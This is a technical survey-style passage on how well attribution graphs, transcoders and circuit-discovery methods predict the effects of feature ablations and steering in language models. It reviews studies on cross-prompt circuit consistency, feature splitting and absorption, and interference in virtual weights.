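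This supports using influence to decide which features to keep in a graph, and it is evidence that the multi-step paths carry information about the original model. The result doesn't test whether graphs can forecast particular answers, because KL divergence is the same whether an ablation makes "Austin" less likely in favour of "Houston" or of "Sacramento", provided the probabilities shift by the same amounts. It is also a weak test of whether influence predicts the size of an effect, because the correlation is between logarithms. If every real effect were proportional to the square of the influence score, the correlation would still be 1.

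A small effect doesn't prove the model ignores a feature, either. Ameisen and colleagues point out that several mechanisms often contribute to an answer in parallel, in which case none of them may be strictly necessary.

To compare pairs of features, the researchers also ablated each feature over a three-layer range, starting at the layer where it reads, and recorded the change in every later feature as a fraction of its original activation. Spearman correlation is 1 when two rankings have the same order and 0 when they are unrelated. Between these changes and the graph's influence scores, it averaged 0.72. If the two measures are related as they would be in a bivariate normal distribution, the graph's scores put two randomly chosen effects in the right order about three times in four.

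That is good enough to be useful for choosing experiments. In the three examples they plotted, few pairs combined high influence with no effect or low influence with a large effect. However, the figure has several limits:

- It ignores signs. Influence scores are unsigned, so Ameisen and colleagues took the absolute value of each change.
- It ignores sizes. Multiplying every real effect by ten would leave the ranking unchanged.
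- It includes direct effects. For features just after the ablated one, much of the agreement is nearly guaranteed. Nearby features may also tend to have both higher influence and larger effects than distant ones, which would raise the correlation even if the graph ranked the features within a given layer badly.
- It covers features that were already active. Dividing by the original activation is impossible for a feature that was at zero, so the test doesn't capture features that an ablation switches on.

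They also call the choice of three layers arbitrary, and they kept attention frozen. The 0.72 therefore measures how well the graph ranks the strength of effects among active features under one patching procedure, not the share of predictions that were correct.

### Comparing the two models' full responses

An influence score only summarizes a graph, so running the local replacement model with the altered feature might give a better forecast. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by making the same change in the local replacement model and the original model, with attention frozen in both, then comparing how the residual stream changed at each later layer. The local replacement model could activate features that were inactive on the prompt, so this test included some responses that an attribution graph omits.

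They tried three changes at a single token position: adding a random direction to the residual stream, adding a feature's encoder vector, and perturbing an earlier feature. They consider the last the most realistic, because a random direction may fall where the model is relatively inactive, and encoder vectors point in the directions to which the replacement model is most sensitive.

One layer after the intervention, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Cosine similarity is 1 for changes in the same direction and 0 for changes at right angles, and 0.8 means an angle of about 37 degrees. For the largest CLT of the 18-layer model, cosine similarity ranged from about 0.6 to 0.8 across layers and kinds of change.

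The two numbers together also indicate whether the predicted change has the right size. If c is the cosine similarity and k is the length of the predicted change divided by the length of the real one, then the squared error, as a fraction of the real change's squared length, is

k² − 2kc + 1

A perfect prediction has an error of 0, and predicting no change gives an error of 1. With a cosine similarity of c = 0.8, an error of about 0.4 means that the predicted change is roughly 0.6 to 1 times as long as the real one (the ratio k), so most of the error comes from its direction. If the prediction were three times as long as the real change, with the same cosine similarity, the error would be 5.2, much worse than predicting no change.

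The similarity in direction between predicted and actual effects declines gradually in later layers, but Ameisen and colleagues describe the effect of compounding errors on size as potentially catastrophic, and worse for larger dictionaries. A researcher can therefore be moderately confident in the predicted direction of an effect one or a few layers later, but much less so at greater depth, and should not assume that predicted sizes in distant layers are accurate.

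They suspect that the frozen normalisation causes the errors in size. If an intervention doubles the whole residual stream, the normalisation divisor in the original model doubles too, so the next layer receives the same input as before. The local replacement model keeps the old divisor, so its next layer receives an input twice as large. That layer may then write too much to the residual stream, and the excess carries forward to later layers. The local replacement model also holds reconstruction errors constant, which causes further prediction errors.

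Per-layer transcoders don't solve the problem. Their directional similarity was broadly the same as that of CLTs. Their squared error was lower one layer after the intervention, but in the largest models it grew slightly faster over several layers. The comparison depends on the strength of the intervention, so Ameisen and colleagues scaled the perturbations to change the next layer by a constant proportion.

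### Why the case studies look better

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that these measurements seem at odds with their successful experiments. They suspect a combination of factors, including the missing normalisation, which would let the predicted magnitudes be badly wrong while the directions remained correlated. It probably also matters that the case studies are coarse, while the comparison of the two models counts every error in the residual stream.

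A good result on one test can occur alongside a bad result on the other. In the 36 + 59 study, the local replacement model could predict incorrectly how much the final-digit pathway weakens, and get many unrelated directions wrong, without changing the finding that this pathway weakens more than the size pathway. The supernode result would still be correct, but only about the relative effects on the two groups.

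The case studies also came from readable graphs, while the measurements used broader sets of features and perturbations. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that their circuits may be accurate at a very coarse level but could be much more faithful to the original model.

### Single-feature ablations in an image generator

*DifFRACT* repeated the pairwise test on FLUX.1[schnell], a model that generates images in four denoising steps. The paper used graphs for 86 target features, 51 in the part of the model that processes the image and 35 in the part that processes the prompt's text. For each graph, it took the 30 features with the most influence on other features, ablated them one at a time in the original model, and measured the change in the other 29 features' preactivations.

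This gave up to 870 ordered pairs per graph, excluding pairs with neither a predicted nor an actual effect. Because the transcoders were per-layer, each ablation subtracted one decoder vector at one layer and couldn't double-count effects. The rest of the model ran unmodified, so attention and normalisation could respond. In that respect, the test is closer to ordinary use of the model than the 20-prompt test, which held attention fixed.

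| | Image targets | Text targets |
|---|---|---|
| Number of graphs | 51 | 35 |
| Mean Spearman correlation | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Lowest and highest Spearman correlation | 0.35 to 0.90 | 0.32 to 0.73 |
| Mean Pearson correlation | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Share of the target's input from features | 46% | 84% |
| Share of the target's input from error nodes | 30% | 4% |

The image result is close to the 0.72 for language models, though the tests differ too much for a precise comparison. The spread among graphs may matter more to someone who has only one graph. A graph with a correlation of 0.9 ranks effects very reliably, whereas one with 0.35 does only modestly better than guessing.

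Even in graphs with fairly good averages, pairs with similar influence scores could have measured effects that differed by a factor of ten or more, mostly among pairs with low or middling influence. The Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line, was higher because a few very influential pairs dominate it. Graphs for this model therefore appear better at identifying the few strongest connections than at ranking the rest. As in the language-model test, the scores had no sign and weren't in the same units as the measured effects, so the test couldn't check predicted sizes.

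In the last two rows of the table, the text graphs are more complete, attributing far more of their targets' input to features and far less to errors, yet they rank the effects of ablations less well. The comparison is loose because the input shares are for the target feature and the correlations are for pairs of other features. Still, a graph's completeness does not seem to be a substitute for testing its forecasts.

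The 86 targets come from the study's own case studies, so they aren't an independent sample. The researchers built about 150 graphs and kept those that suggested a testable hypothesis, whether or not the intervention later worked. Within each graph, they selected the features to test by influence ranking rather than by hand.

### Features from a known mechanism in GPT-2

Another check is to trace a prompt whose mechanism researchers already largely know. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* does this with GPT-2 Small and the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which the model should continue with a number greater than 11. Hanna, Liu and Variengien showed in 2023 that certain MLP neurons work together on this task to suppress years before the starting year and promote later ones.

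Goodfire trained a CLT with about 590,000 features and traced this one prompt. For each of the ten most likely outputs, the researchers selected the 16 features with the strongest direct edges to it. They then ran about 100 versions of the sentence with different starting years and calculated how much each feature directly raised or lowered the score of every possible ending year. These calculations show what the features would add on prompts other than the traced one, but they are not interventions.

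The most influential feature for the ending "18" suppressed ending years below about 12 and promoted those above, and this boundary didn't move when the starting year changed. With a starting year of 1790, the feature still promoted 62, an impossible ending. It had seemed to fit the known mechanism because it was active on larger years in texts full of dates and its boundary was just above the traced starting year. Another strong feature had a similar fixed boundary at around 15.

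On the traced prompt, a researcher could reasonably forecast that ablating either feature would make endings just above the boundary less likely. But the label "greater than the starting year" would be wrong, because the feature doesn't calculate the comparison. A different feature was active only for starting years from 6 to 14, where it promoted endings from about 10 to 30. The CLT may therefore represent a general comparison as a collection of narrow-range features, with each graph showing only those relevant to its prompt.

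Goodfire found several interpretable features, including some for odd and even numbers, and considers the replication a success overall. Some features seem to compare numbers in ordinary text but make the same contribution whatever the starting year, and the team can't fully explain why. It suggests the reason may be that the calculation isolates each feature, while the examples of ordinary text reflect many features working together.

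### What a successful intervention proves

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, treat intervention as the best available standard for explanations of a model's internal states. In their view, swapping "Texas" for "California" in the Dallas question turned the graph from a hypothesis into a finding. The production model generates the answer after the swap, so if the transcoder that supplied the features misrepresented the computation, the predicted effects would tend not to appear.

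They also argue that this check only reduces the problem of relying on a substitute, because the features that researchers manipulate still belong to the transcoder. The experiment shows that pushing the original model's activity in the direction called "Texas" or "California" changes its answer, but not that the model uses those directions as its own units or has no other route to the answer. Šekrst and Geld compare the replacement model to a model organism in biology, which researchers use to draw conclusions about another organism based on a similarity they seldom test.

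An intervention can succeed through a route that the model doesn't normally use. In the GPT2-small task that ends with "Mary", researchers found that changing a single direction inside an MLP layer could strongly affect the answer by activating a normally dormant pathway, while replacing the layer's entire activity did not. Large steering factors make this a greater concern because they take the model further from its usual states.

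Passing a test also doesn't rule out other hypotheses that would pass it. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* examines an earlier causal test on artificial graphs with known answers and warns that the test may not reject false or incomplete hypotheses. Ameisen and colleagues describe one such hypothesis for attribution graphs. Because the edges are linear, the model's nonlinear behaviour has to be accounted for elsewhere. Some of it becomes multi-step paths and some stays in the frozen attention and normalisation, but the CLT may have replaced the rest with a linear shortcut that is often correct. Interventions within the range where the shortcut works wouldn't reveal it.

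Lange, who studies unfaithful circuits in CLTs, thinks it goes too far to define faithfulness as simply behaving alike on unfamiliar inputs. Two models could both multiply any pair of numbers perfectly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. Their answers would always match, even though they use different mechanisms.

Interventions can be better than output tests at showing which method a model uses to multiply, because changing a running total halfway through repeated addition has different consequences from changing a carried digit in the school method. But in circuit tracing, the transcoder determines which intermediate steps a researcher can intervene on. If it represents the school method while the original model adds repeatedly, the researcher can steer a carried digit but not the running total. Steering the carried digit might then fail, which would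 be informative, or it might change the answer in the expected direction for some other reason.

How much this matters depends on the forecast. Running the experiment is enough to show whether suppressing "Texas" makes "Austin" less likely on the traced prompt, whatever the original model's true units are. Inferring that the model looked up the state before the capital requires more evidence, such as several interventions on different steps that agree, with controls and with layers and factors fixed beforehand. Neuron circuits like those of Arora and colleagues avoid one part of the problem because researchers intervene on the original model's own units.

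## Whether the same circuit appears on other prompts

A graph traced on one prompt can predict the effect of an ablation on another only if the features in the graph are active there too, because setting a feature to zero changes nothing if it was already at zero. The features also have to play the same role on both prompts, since one that promotes the answer on the first might not affect the answer on the second.

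Anthropic's researchers checked the first condition on a small scale. They wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a general feature for saying "during", which would be active on all of them. Each feature they found was active on only some of the prompts, and features appeared narrower in larger CLTs.

Each feature may represent a different context in which "during" comes next. In a graph, a researcher would probably group the active ones into a supernode labelled "say during". That label fits all twelve prompts, even though the features in the supernode aren't all active on every prompt. Suppose the supernode for one prompt has six features, and only two of them are active on a second prompt. Ablating all six on the second prompt removes only those two features' contributions and doesn't directly affect any other features that promote "during" there.

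### Feature splitting and absorption

In larger dictionaries, several narrow features often replace a broad one, which researchers call feature splitting. A small dictionary might have one feature for saying "during", while a larger one has separate features for "during" in sentences about wars, meals and meetings. The narrow features can match the MLP's output more closely in their own contexts, and only one of them needs to be active at a time, so splitting adds little to the sparsity penalty.

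The penalty can also cause a broad feature to stay off on some inputs it should cover, which researchers call feature absorption. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for US cities and another for New York. Both should be active on a prompt about New York, but the penalty is lower if the New York feature also writes what the general feature would have written, so the general feature stays off. Anthropic's researchers give the example of a feature for US cities except New York and Los Angeles. Ablating such a feature would not change an answer about New York, even if the original model handles New York and Chicago in the same way, so a forecast based on a traced prompt about Chicago could be wrong.

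Using a smaller dictionary may give broader features, but it captures less of the model's computation, so the error nodes grow.

Features can also differ between prompts more than the underlying neurons do. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) traced Gemma 3 4B on a request to translate a Russian word, which the model answers with "red". Two transcoder features for "red" each picked out a cluster of activations from the same neuron, which also responds to other things, and the two features drew on nearly the same set of neurons. The paper presents this as weak evidence about a single prompt. But if only one of the two features were active on another prompt, the graphs for the two prompts would differ even though much the same neurons were involved.

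A feature's role can be hard to tell from one prompt, even when the feature recurs on others. Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, describe a feature that is most active on the word "is" in the Dallas question and looks like a detector for that word. On other prompts it is most active on other small words that come just before "capital", so it probably promotes "capital" as the next word. Because of ambiguities like this, they grouped features by their behaviour across several prompts.

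### How much of a circuit recurs within a task

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) measured the consistency and specificity of circuits on a larger scale. A circuit is consistent if most of its units recur across examples of the same task, and specific if removing it harms performance on that task more than removing another task's circuit does. They tested five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, the name-completion task with Mary and John, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of science exam questions.

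For each of 1,000 examples per task, they scored every unit and took the top 10% as that example's circuit. They first used attention heads and whole MLP blocks as units, then individual MLP neurons. Their main scoring method was EAP-IG, a version of attribution patching that averages slopes at several points between the prompt and an altered prompt with a different answer. They repeated the work with RelP, which holds attention patterns and normalisation fixed when computing slopes, much as attribution graphs do.

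The task's shared circuit S_P contains every unit that appears in at least a fraction P of the n example circuits. If C_i is the circuit for example i, then

Reuse@P = (1/n) Σ_i |S_P ∩ C_i| / |C_i|

This is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the shared circuit. If an example's circuit has ten units and nine of them appear in at least half of the task's circuits, the example contributes 0.9 to the average at P = 50%.

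To measure specificity, Li and Subramani ablated a task's shared circuit and recorded the loss of accuracy on 200 other examples. They then subtracted the average loss on the same task when they ablated the other five tasks' circuits instead. A difference of zero means that ablating the task's own circuit reduces accuracy no more than ablating another task's circuit does on average.

| | Heads and MLP blocks | Neurons |
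|---|---|---|
| Median reuse at P = 50%, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median reuse at P = 50%, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity gap, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

The high reuse of heads and MLP blocks is less impressive than it looks. Gemma 2 2B has 234 of these units, 26 of which are MLP blocks, so a 10% circuit has 24 units. On addition, the average circuit included 23.7 of the 26 MLP blocks. Such a circuit recurs because it contains nearly every MLP block, and ablating it damages every task for the same reason. Li and Subramani found a similar pattern in Llama-3.2-3B, where 14 of the 17 units common to all six tasks were MLP blocks. The other three were heads, one of which mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text.

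The neuron result is more relevant to attribution graphs. Its 3.9% reuse is far above chance, because almost no neuron would reach the top 10% on half of the examples by luck. But reuse at a 50% threshold can be much lower than the overlap between two examples. If every relevant neuron appeared independently in 40% of the circuits, reuse would be zero, yet any two circuits would share about 40% of their neurons. Pairwise overlap is more useful for predicting from one traced prompt to one new prompt, so the 3.9% figure may make the problem look worse than it is.

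The few neurons that did recur were often important. Under EAP-IG, ablating a task's shared neurons reduced accuracy more than ablating a random set of the same size, by an average of 49% of baseline accuracy. The effect was small for Boolean logic and absent for name completion. An edit aimed at neurons that recur across many examples might therefore work well on most of these tasks, but a single example isn't enough to identify those neurons.

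The scoring method also made a large difference to the circuit. Li and Subramani measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of units in both circuits divided by the number in either. At the level of heads and MLP blocks, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23 on average, while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. So some of the variation researchers find between circuits must come from their methods rather than the model.

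### Sparse-autoencoder features

Li and Subramani repeated the measurements on Gemma-2-2B with SAE features. They used one SAE with about 16,000 features for the residual stream after each of the 26 layers. As in a local replacement model, they added the reconstruction errors back and held them fixed.

The features behaved much like neurons. Average reuse was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons in the same model. For heads and MLP blocks, it was over 90% on every task. Most of the difference between features and neurons came from addition, where reuse was 41% for features and 4% for neurons. On Boolean logic and the science questions, feature reuse was between 2% and 5%. The specificity gap averaged 28.3% of baseline accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons.

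The name-completion task gave the result least favourable to forecasting. Ablating the 256 features that recurred in at least half of the examples left the model's accuracy at 100%. Ablating each example's own circuit instead lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20 nats, a fall in probability by a factor of at least 160,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from example to example.

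The 17.3% figure is for SAE features, not transcoder features, and Li and Subramani tested no CLTs. Splitting affects transcoders as well as SAEs, so it would be surprising if transcoder features were as consistent as MLP blocks, but the figure isn't an estimate for attribution graphs. The effect of dictionary size may differ too. When Li and Subramani used SAEs with four times as many features on three of the tasks, reuse stayed the same on two and fell slightly on addition, a smaller fall than one might have expected from the "during" test.

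Some evidence suggests a similar division among transcoder features. Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied models that grade text from 1 to 5. They examined the most active transcoder features in Gemma-3-12B wherever an MLP belonged to the circuit for grading grammar. Most of these features were active on every prompt and seemed to encode only that the next token would be a number. A smaller group varied with the prompt and tracked the grade itself. They interpreted selected features by hand and didn't ablate them individually, so the evidence for what each feature does is only suggestive.

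### Changing the wording

A new prompt is often a paraphrase of the one that was traced. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reran circuit discovery on resampled and paraphrased data to test how the circuits change. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, then tried to separate instability caused by the method from instability caused by the model.

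Wu and colleagues trace part of the difference between circuits found on different samples of the same data to how EAP-IG scores edges, the connections between heads and MLP blocks. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in an activation by the average slope over the steps of that change. Suppose an activation rises by 1 in the first of two steps, where the slope is 5, and doesn't move in the second, where the slope is 1. EAP-IG gives a score of 1 × 3 = 3, although the activation contributed 5. Wu and colleagues' method, CEAP, multiplies each slope by the change during that step and gives 5. With CEAP, circuits from different samples overlapped about as much as with EAP-IG, and often more.

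Better scoring didn't remove the differences between wordings. Wu and colleagues took 1,000 samples of a task written in several templates and found a circuit for each one separately. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, with circuits overlapping substantially within each group and hardly at all between them. They also found different circuits for different templates on two other tasks, and in the similarly small Pythia-160M. They argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because nobody can list all the ways of expressing the task.

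Sparse models, whose weights are mostly zero, have smaller circuits, but those circuits weren't clearly more consistent across prompts. Wu and colleagues found that circuits for different templates overlapped more in sparser models, but so did circuits for different tasks. This suggests that the sparser models may have been using the same parts for more purposes.

Feldhus and colleagues got a more encouraging result with larger models. They traced circuits for judging grammar (CoLA), the similarity of two sentences (STS-B) and whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI). They then reworded the instructions, and in a second version also renamed labels in the prompt, for example from "Sentence:" to "Input:". The table gives the Jaccard overlap of the 100 strongest edges. The first column of figures compares circuits from two random halves of the original data, and the others compare the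 original circuit with one traced on the reworded prompts.

| Model and task | Two halves of the data | Instruction reworded | Labels renamed too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, CoLA | 75.6% | 67.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, STS-B | 75.2% | 59.6% | 31.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MNLI | 61.7% | 74.0% | 48.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B, CoLA | 34.9% | 56.2% | 34.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B, STS-B | 77.2% | 59.4% | 45.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B, MNLI | 64.8% | 53.6% | 43.1% |

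The columns average 65%, 62% and 42%. Feldhus and colleagues conclude that rewording the instruction changes a circuit about as much as resampling the data does. That is fair on average, but rewording has the larger effect on some tasks and resampling on others. The halves also contain fewer examples than the full datasets, so their circuits are noisier and the comparison understates the effect of rewording. Renaming the labels clearly lowered the scores, even though a person would hardly notice the change.

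Both studies compared edges between heads and MLP blocks, so the kind of unit doesn't explain why their results differ. More likely reasons are:

- Feldhus and colleagues combined the scores from over a hundred pairs of prompts before choosing edges, which lets edges that matter on many prompts rise to the top. Wu and colleagues chose edges separately for each sample.
- The rewording in the judge study left the text to be graded unchanged. A new template for subject-verb agreement changes the sentence whose verb the model has to supply.
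- The models in the judge comparison were roughly 50 to 100 times larger. Larger models might use more general circuits, but the judge study doesn't show a simple trend. Gemma-3-27B had less overlap between halves of the data than Gemma-3-12B on all three of these tasks.

An attribution graph comes from a single prompt, as do the circuits of Wu and colleagues, and its units are much finer than heads or MLP blocks. Both properties make low overlap between circuits from different prompts more likely, so Wu and colleagues' result is probably the better guide to what to expect from one graph.

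Units that recur across prompts may still carry different information. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) found that circuits for individual name-completion prompts form distinct clusters. Heads receive systematically different signals across the clusters, corresponding to different ways of identifying the right name. When Franco and colleagues gave the task in four languages, the models reused heads across languages, but the signals were often specific to one language, a difference that comparing only the lists of heads would have missed.

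### Shared cores and families of circuits

Circuits for different prompts can overlap little and still all share some edges. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) traced 500-edge circuits in GPT-2 small for one name-completion prompt and for other prompts of the same task, plus one averaged over 1,000 prompts. All of the circuits had 66 edges in common, or 13% of each circuit. Random circuits of this size would have practically no edges common to all of them.

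Another 23 edges appeared in every circuit except the one for the original prompt, so tracing only that prompt would have missed them. Wu and Barez also show a case where a prompt's own circuit failed to reproduce the model's answer, while circuits traced on other prompts succeeded. They blame this on noisy slopes and on scoring edges one at a time, which ignores their combined effects. Some differences between single-prompt circuits therefore arise because a circuit is wrong even for the prompt it was traced on.

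*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports that feature-level attribution graphs for a given concept share a stable core across prompts. These graphs explain the output of a probe, a simple classifier that reads a concept from the model's activations. The paper also reports that graphs for probes at neighbouring layers overlap by about 0.9 from the early middle layers onward. That figure compares graphs on the same prompt, so it doesn't measure how well a graph carries over to a new prompt.

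The number of circuits a task has can depend on how strictly one compares them. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, divided addition into 64 subtasks by the number of digits in each operand, from one to eight. For each subtask, Sun scored and ranked all of the roughly 79,000 edges in Gemma-2-2B. Comparing full rankings avoids treating an edge just below a cut-off as absent.

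Sun then linked any two subtasks whose rankings had a correlation above a chosen threshold. At a threshold of 0.4, all 64 subtasks formed one family, which suggests that some parts of the model matter for addition in general. At 0.6 there were about five families, including one for numbers of equal length and separate ones for sums with the longer number first and sums with it second. At thresholds near 1, each subtask formed its own family.

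These families were related to the model's accuracy. Swapping the lengths of the two operands changed accuracy by more than 20% in some cases, even though the order of the operands doesn't affect the sum. Within a family, accuracy declined smoothly as the numbers got longer, and different subtasks shared many of their top 200 edges. This is evidence that at least some differences between circuits are real. A graph traced on a sum of two two-digit numbers might predict the effects of interventions well on other sums of that form but poorly on a six-digit number plus a one-digit number.

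### Different units with the same function

Low overlap would matter less if different circuits did the same thing. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) make the best case that they do, in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They gave five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, a copying task in which the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C, and has to continue with D. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data, and extracted 75 circuits by removing edges that had little effect on the output.

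Bayat Makou and colleagues found different edges in the circuits for common and rare tokens, but each circuit worked about as well on the other groups of tokens. In all models except the smallest, the edges common to most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between the groups also indicated that their representations were interchangeable. Repeating the extraction on tokens from the same group gave different edges too, so the method seems to find one of many adequate circuits each time.

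They checked that these tests could detect a real difference by training small transformers to either copy from the prompt or ignore it and answer from memory, depending on a cue. Ablations confirmed that the two behaviors relied on different parts of the model, and the circuit tests detected the difference. Low overlap alone is therefore poor evidence that a model uses two mechanisms. The studies of templates would be more convincing with such transfer tests.

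This is of limited help to a forecaster because Bayat Makou and colleagues mainly tested whether a circuit is sufficient, by keeping its edges and corrupting the rest. An ablation removes the circuit and keeps the rest. If a model has two interchangeable routes to an answer, each route passes the sufficiency test on every prompt, but ablating either one may leave the answer unchanged. A forecaster using a graph that showed only one of the routes would then wrongly expect ablating it to change the answer. Bayat Makou and colleagues also compared edges between whole heads and MLP blocks, and explicitly leave open whether features within a component specialise.

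The reply is more persuasive for interventions that add a feature, because adding a feature's decoder vector to the residual stream has an effect whether or not the feature was active. If two narrow "during" features write similar vectors, steering with either should have similar results on a prompt where only one is normally active, though ablating the inactive one would still do nothing. This may partly explain why steering vectors can be stable even when the circuits used to find them are not.

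Some low overlap also comes from differences in the prompts' content rather than in the mechanism. When researchers count shared features, "Texas" in the Dallas question and "California" in the Oakland question count as different, although they play the same role. The features that select a name in the name-completion task may also differ between examples only because the names differ. In such cases, a prediction could carry over from one prompt to the next if the researcher can identify which feature on the new prompt plays the role of "Texas".

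Some mismatches are less benign. Wu and colleagues took a circuit from one sentence and patched it in another. The circuit should have promoted plural verbs, but the model favoured singular ones.

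## Feature connections that hold for every prompt

Different prompts often activate different features, so comparing their graphs is a poor way to find the connections a model has in general. But the transcoder's trained weights are the same on every prompt. If researchers could read a circuit from those weights, they would only need to know which features were active on a new prompt to predict the effects of an intervention there. Ameisen and colleagues describe the goal of circuit research as finding a circuit that is valid on all inputs.

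### What a virtual weight includes

The virtual weight from a source feature s to a target feature t in a later layer of a CLT is

V_st = (sum of the decoder vectors of s for layers ℓ_s to ℓ_t − 1) · (encoder vector of t)

where ℓ_s and ℓ_t are the layers at which the two features read. For example, if s writes to two layers before t reads, and those decoder vectors have products of 0.3 and 0.2 with t's encoder vector, the virtual weight is 0.5. An activation of 4 in s then adds 2 to t's preactivation at the same token, apart from any rescaling by normalisation.

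This covers only the direct path through the residual stream. An edge in an attribution graph also includes what attention heads carry from s to t. Neither includes effects that pass through a third feature.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) show in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that virtual weights can be misleading when they leave out attention. They trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and a transcoder for its MLP, then calculated every virtual weight between its tokens, positions, features and outputs. One feature is active on line breaks in blocks of computer code. It depends on attention to earlier tokens that are typical of code, while negative direct weights keep it off on other kinds of white space. Its largest positive direct weights come from positions in the text, which alone would suggest that it responds to position. But attention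 also carries position information, which almost exactly cancels the direct input, leaving at most about 30% of the input required to activate the feature.

### Large weights between unrelated features

A more general problem is interference, which results from superposition. The features' encoder and decoder vectors overlap, so nearly every pair of features has a nonzero virtual weight, even if the two are never active together.

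With enough pairs, some of these weights will be large by chance. Two random directions in a 1,000-dimensional space typically have a cosine similarity of about ±0.03. But a CLT with 10 million features has up to 50 trillion pairs, and if the features' directions were random, thousands of pairs would have a similarity above 0.2.

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) reproduced the problem in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, using a small network trained on a known computation. The network calculated 128 outputs from 128 inputs, but all the information had to pass through 16 dimensions. Only about 200 of the 16,384 possible connections belonged to the intended computation. The trained network also had virtual weights for the others, and these overlapped in size with the weights of the intended connections, so a size cut-off couldn't separate the two.

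One way to identify a real connection is to remove it and check whether the network's predictions get worse. Doing this for every pair of features in a large model would take far too much computation. Olah and colleagues report that they studied attribution graphs mainly to avoid interference, since a graph includes only features active on the same prompt.

Ameisen and colleagues looked for interference in their 18-layer research model. They took 1,000 features from pruned graphs for addition prompts, with equal numbers from each layer, and calculated all their incoming and outgoing virtual weights. They then checked which pairs of features were ever active together in about 150 million tokens of the CLT's training text. The smallest weights mostly connected features that were never active together, but so did a significant proportion of the positive weights above the 99.9999th percentile.

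They consider this suggestive rather than conclusive, because the sample may have missed the rare text where a pair does interact. This is a particular concern for features chosen from addition prompts, since sums are uncommon in ordinary text. A large negative weight may also look unused because it suppresses the target whenever the source is active, so the two are never active together.

Turner and colleagues found a clearer case in their one-layer model. The largest direct weight from the input token "IN" promotes the output "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this weight affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse. The weight connects the input token to the output token without passing through any features, so transcoder errors can't explain it.

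### Correcting the weights with co-activation statistics

One remedy is to multiply each virtual weight by a measure of how much the two features are active together. For a source i and a target j, Ameisen and colleagues define the expected residual attribution (ERA) as

ERA_ij = E[1(a_j > 0) · a_i] · V_ij

E is the average over all tokens in a dataset, a_i and a_j are the activations of the source and target, and 1(a_j > 0) equals 1 when the target is active and 0 otherwise. ERA is the average direct contribution of the source, counting only tokens on which the target is active.

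Weak activations often occur on text that has little to do with a feature's main meaning. The target-weighted version, TWERA, gives them less weight:

TWERA_ij = (E[a_j · a_i] / E[a_j]) · V_ij

Suppose a target is active on 20 of 1,000 tokens, with an activation of 9 on ten of them and 1 on the other ten. The table gives the scores for five possible sources.

| When the source is active | Virtual weight | ERA | TWERA |
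|---|---|---|---|
| At 2 on the ten strong tokens | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.9 |
| At 2 on the ten weak tokens | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Never at the same time as the target | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| At 30 on all twenty tokens | 0.05 | 0.03 | 1.5 |
| At 2 on fifty other tokens, where it keeps the target off | −4 | 0 | 0 |

Both corrections remove the weight of 3, which would otherwise be the largest positive connection. TWERA also separates the first two sources, which have the same ERA. Ameisen and colleagues saw a similar improvement for a real feature that promotes the names of games. Many of its largest raw weights had no clear relation to games, but far more of the top connections made sense when they sorted by TWERA. A connection to a feature for Ultimate frisbee ranked highly by both raw weight and TWERA.

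The source with a weight of only 0.05 now has the highest score, because it is so active whenever the target is. Ameisen and colleagues found many tiny weights with high TWERA values. This source does add 1.5 to the target each time, so the score isn't exactly wrong. But if the source is also active on most other text, it doesn't help explain why the target is active on these twenty tokens in particular.

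The last source has a strong effect, but both scores are zero because the target is never active when the source is. The corrections can't distinguish successful inhibition from a connection that does nothing.

Both scores also depend on the dataset. Two features that are never active together in news articles may often be active together in chat transcripts, so scores computed on one dataset could be badly wrong for the other. Interventions raise the same problem, because researchers sometimes activate a feature on a prompt where it would normally be off. If they activate the source with the weight of 3 while the target is active, each unit of the source's activation adds 3 to the target's preactivation. ERA and TWERA would predict no direct effect, while the raw virtual weight would predict it correctly. A filter can therefore make predictions about interventions less accurate even if it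 improves the description of ordinary behaviour.

### Whether better filters would be enough

In small networks, researchers can filter out interference much more accurately. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, rebuilt the 128-input network and trained a score for every virtual weight. At each training step, they favoured a random number of the top-scoring weights, suppressed the rest, and adjusted the scores to reduce the network's error. The trained scores identified the real connections far better than raw weights, ERA or TWERA did. Training also tests weights in combination, so it can capture interactions that are missed when weights are removed one at a time.

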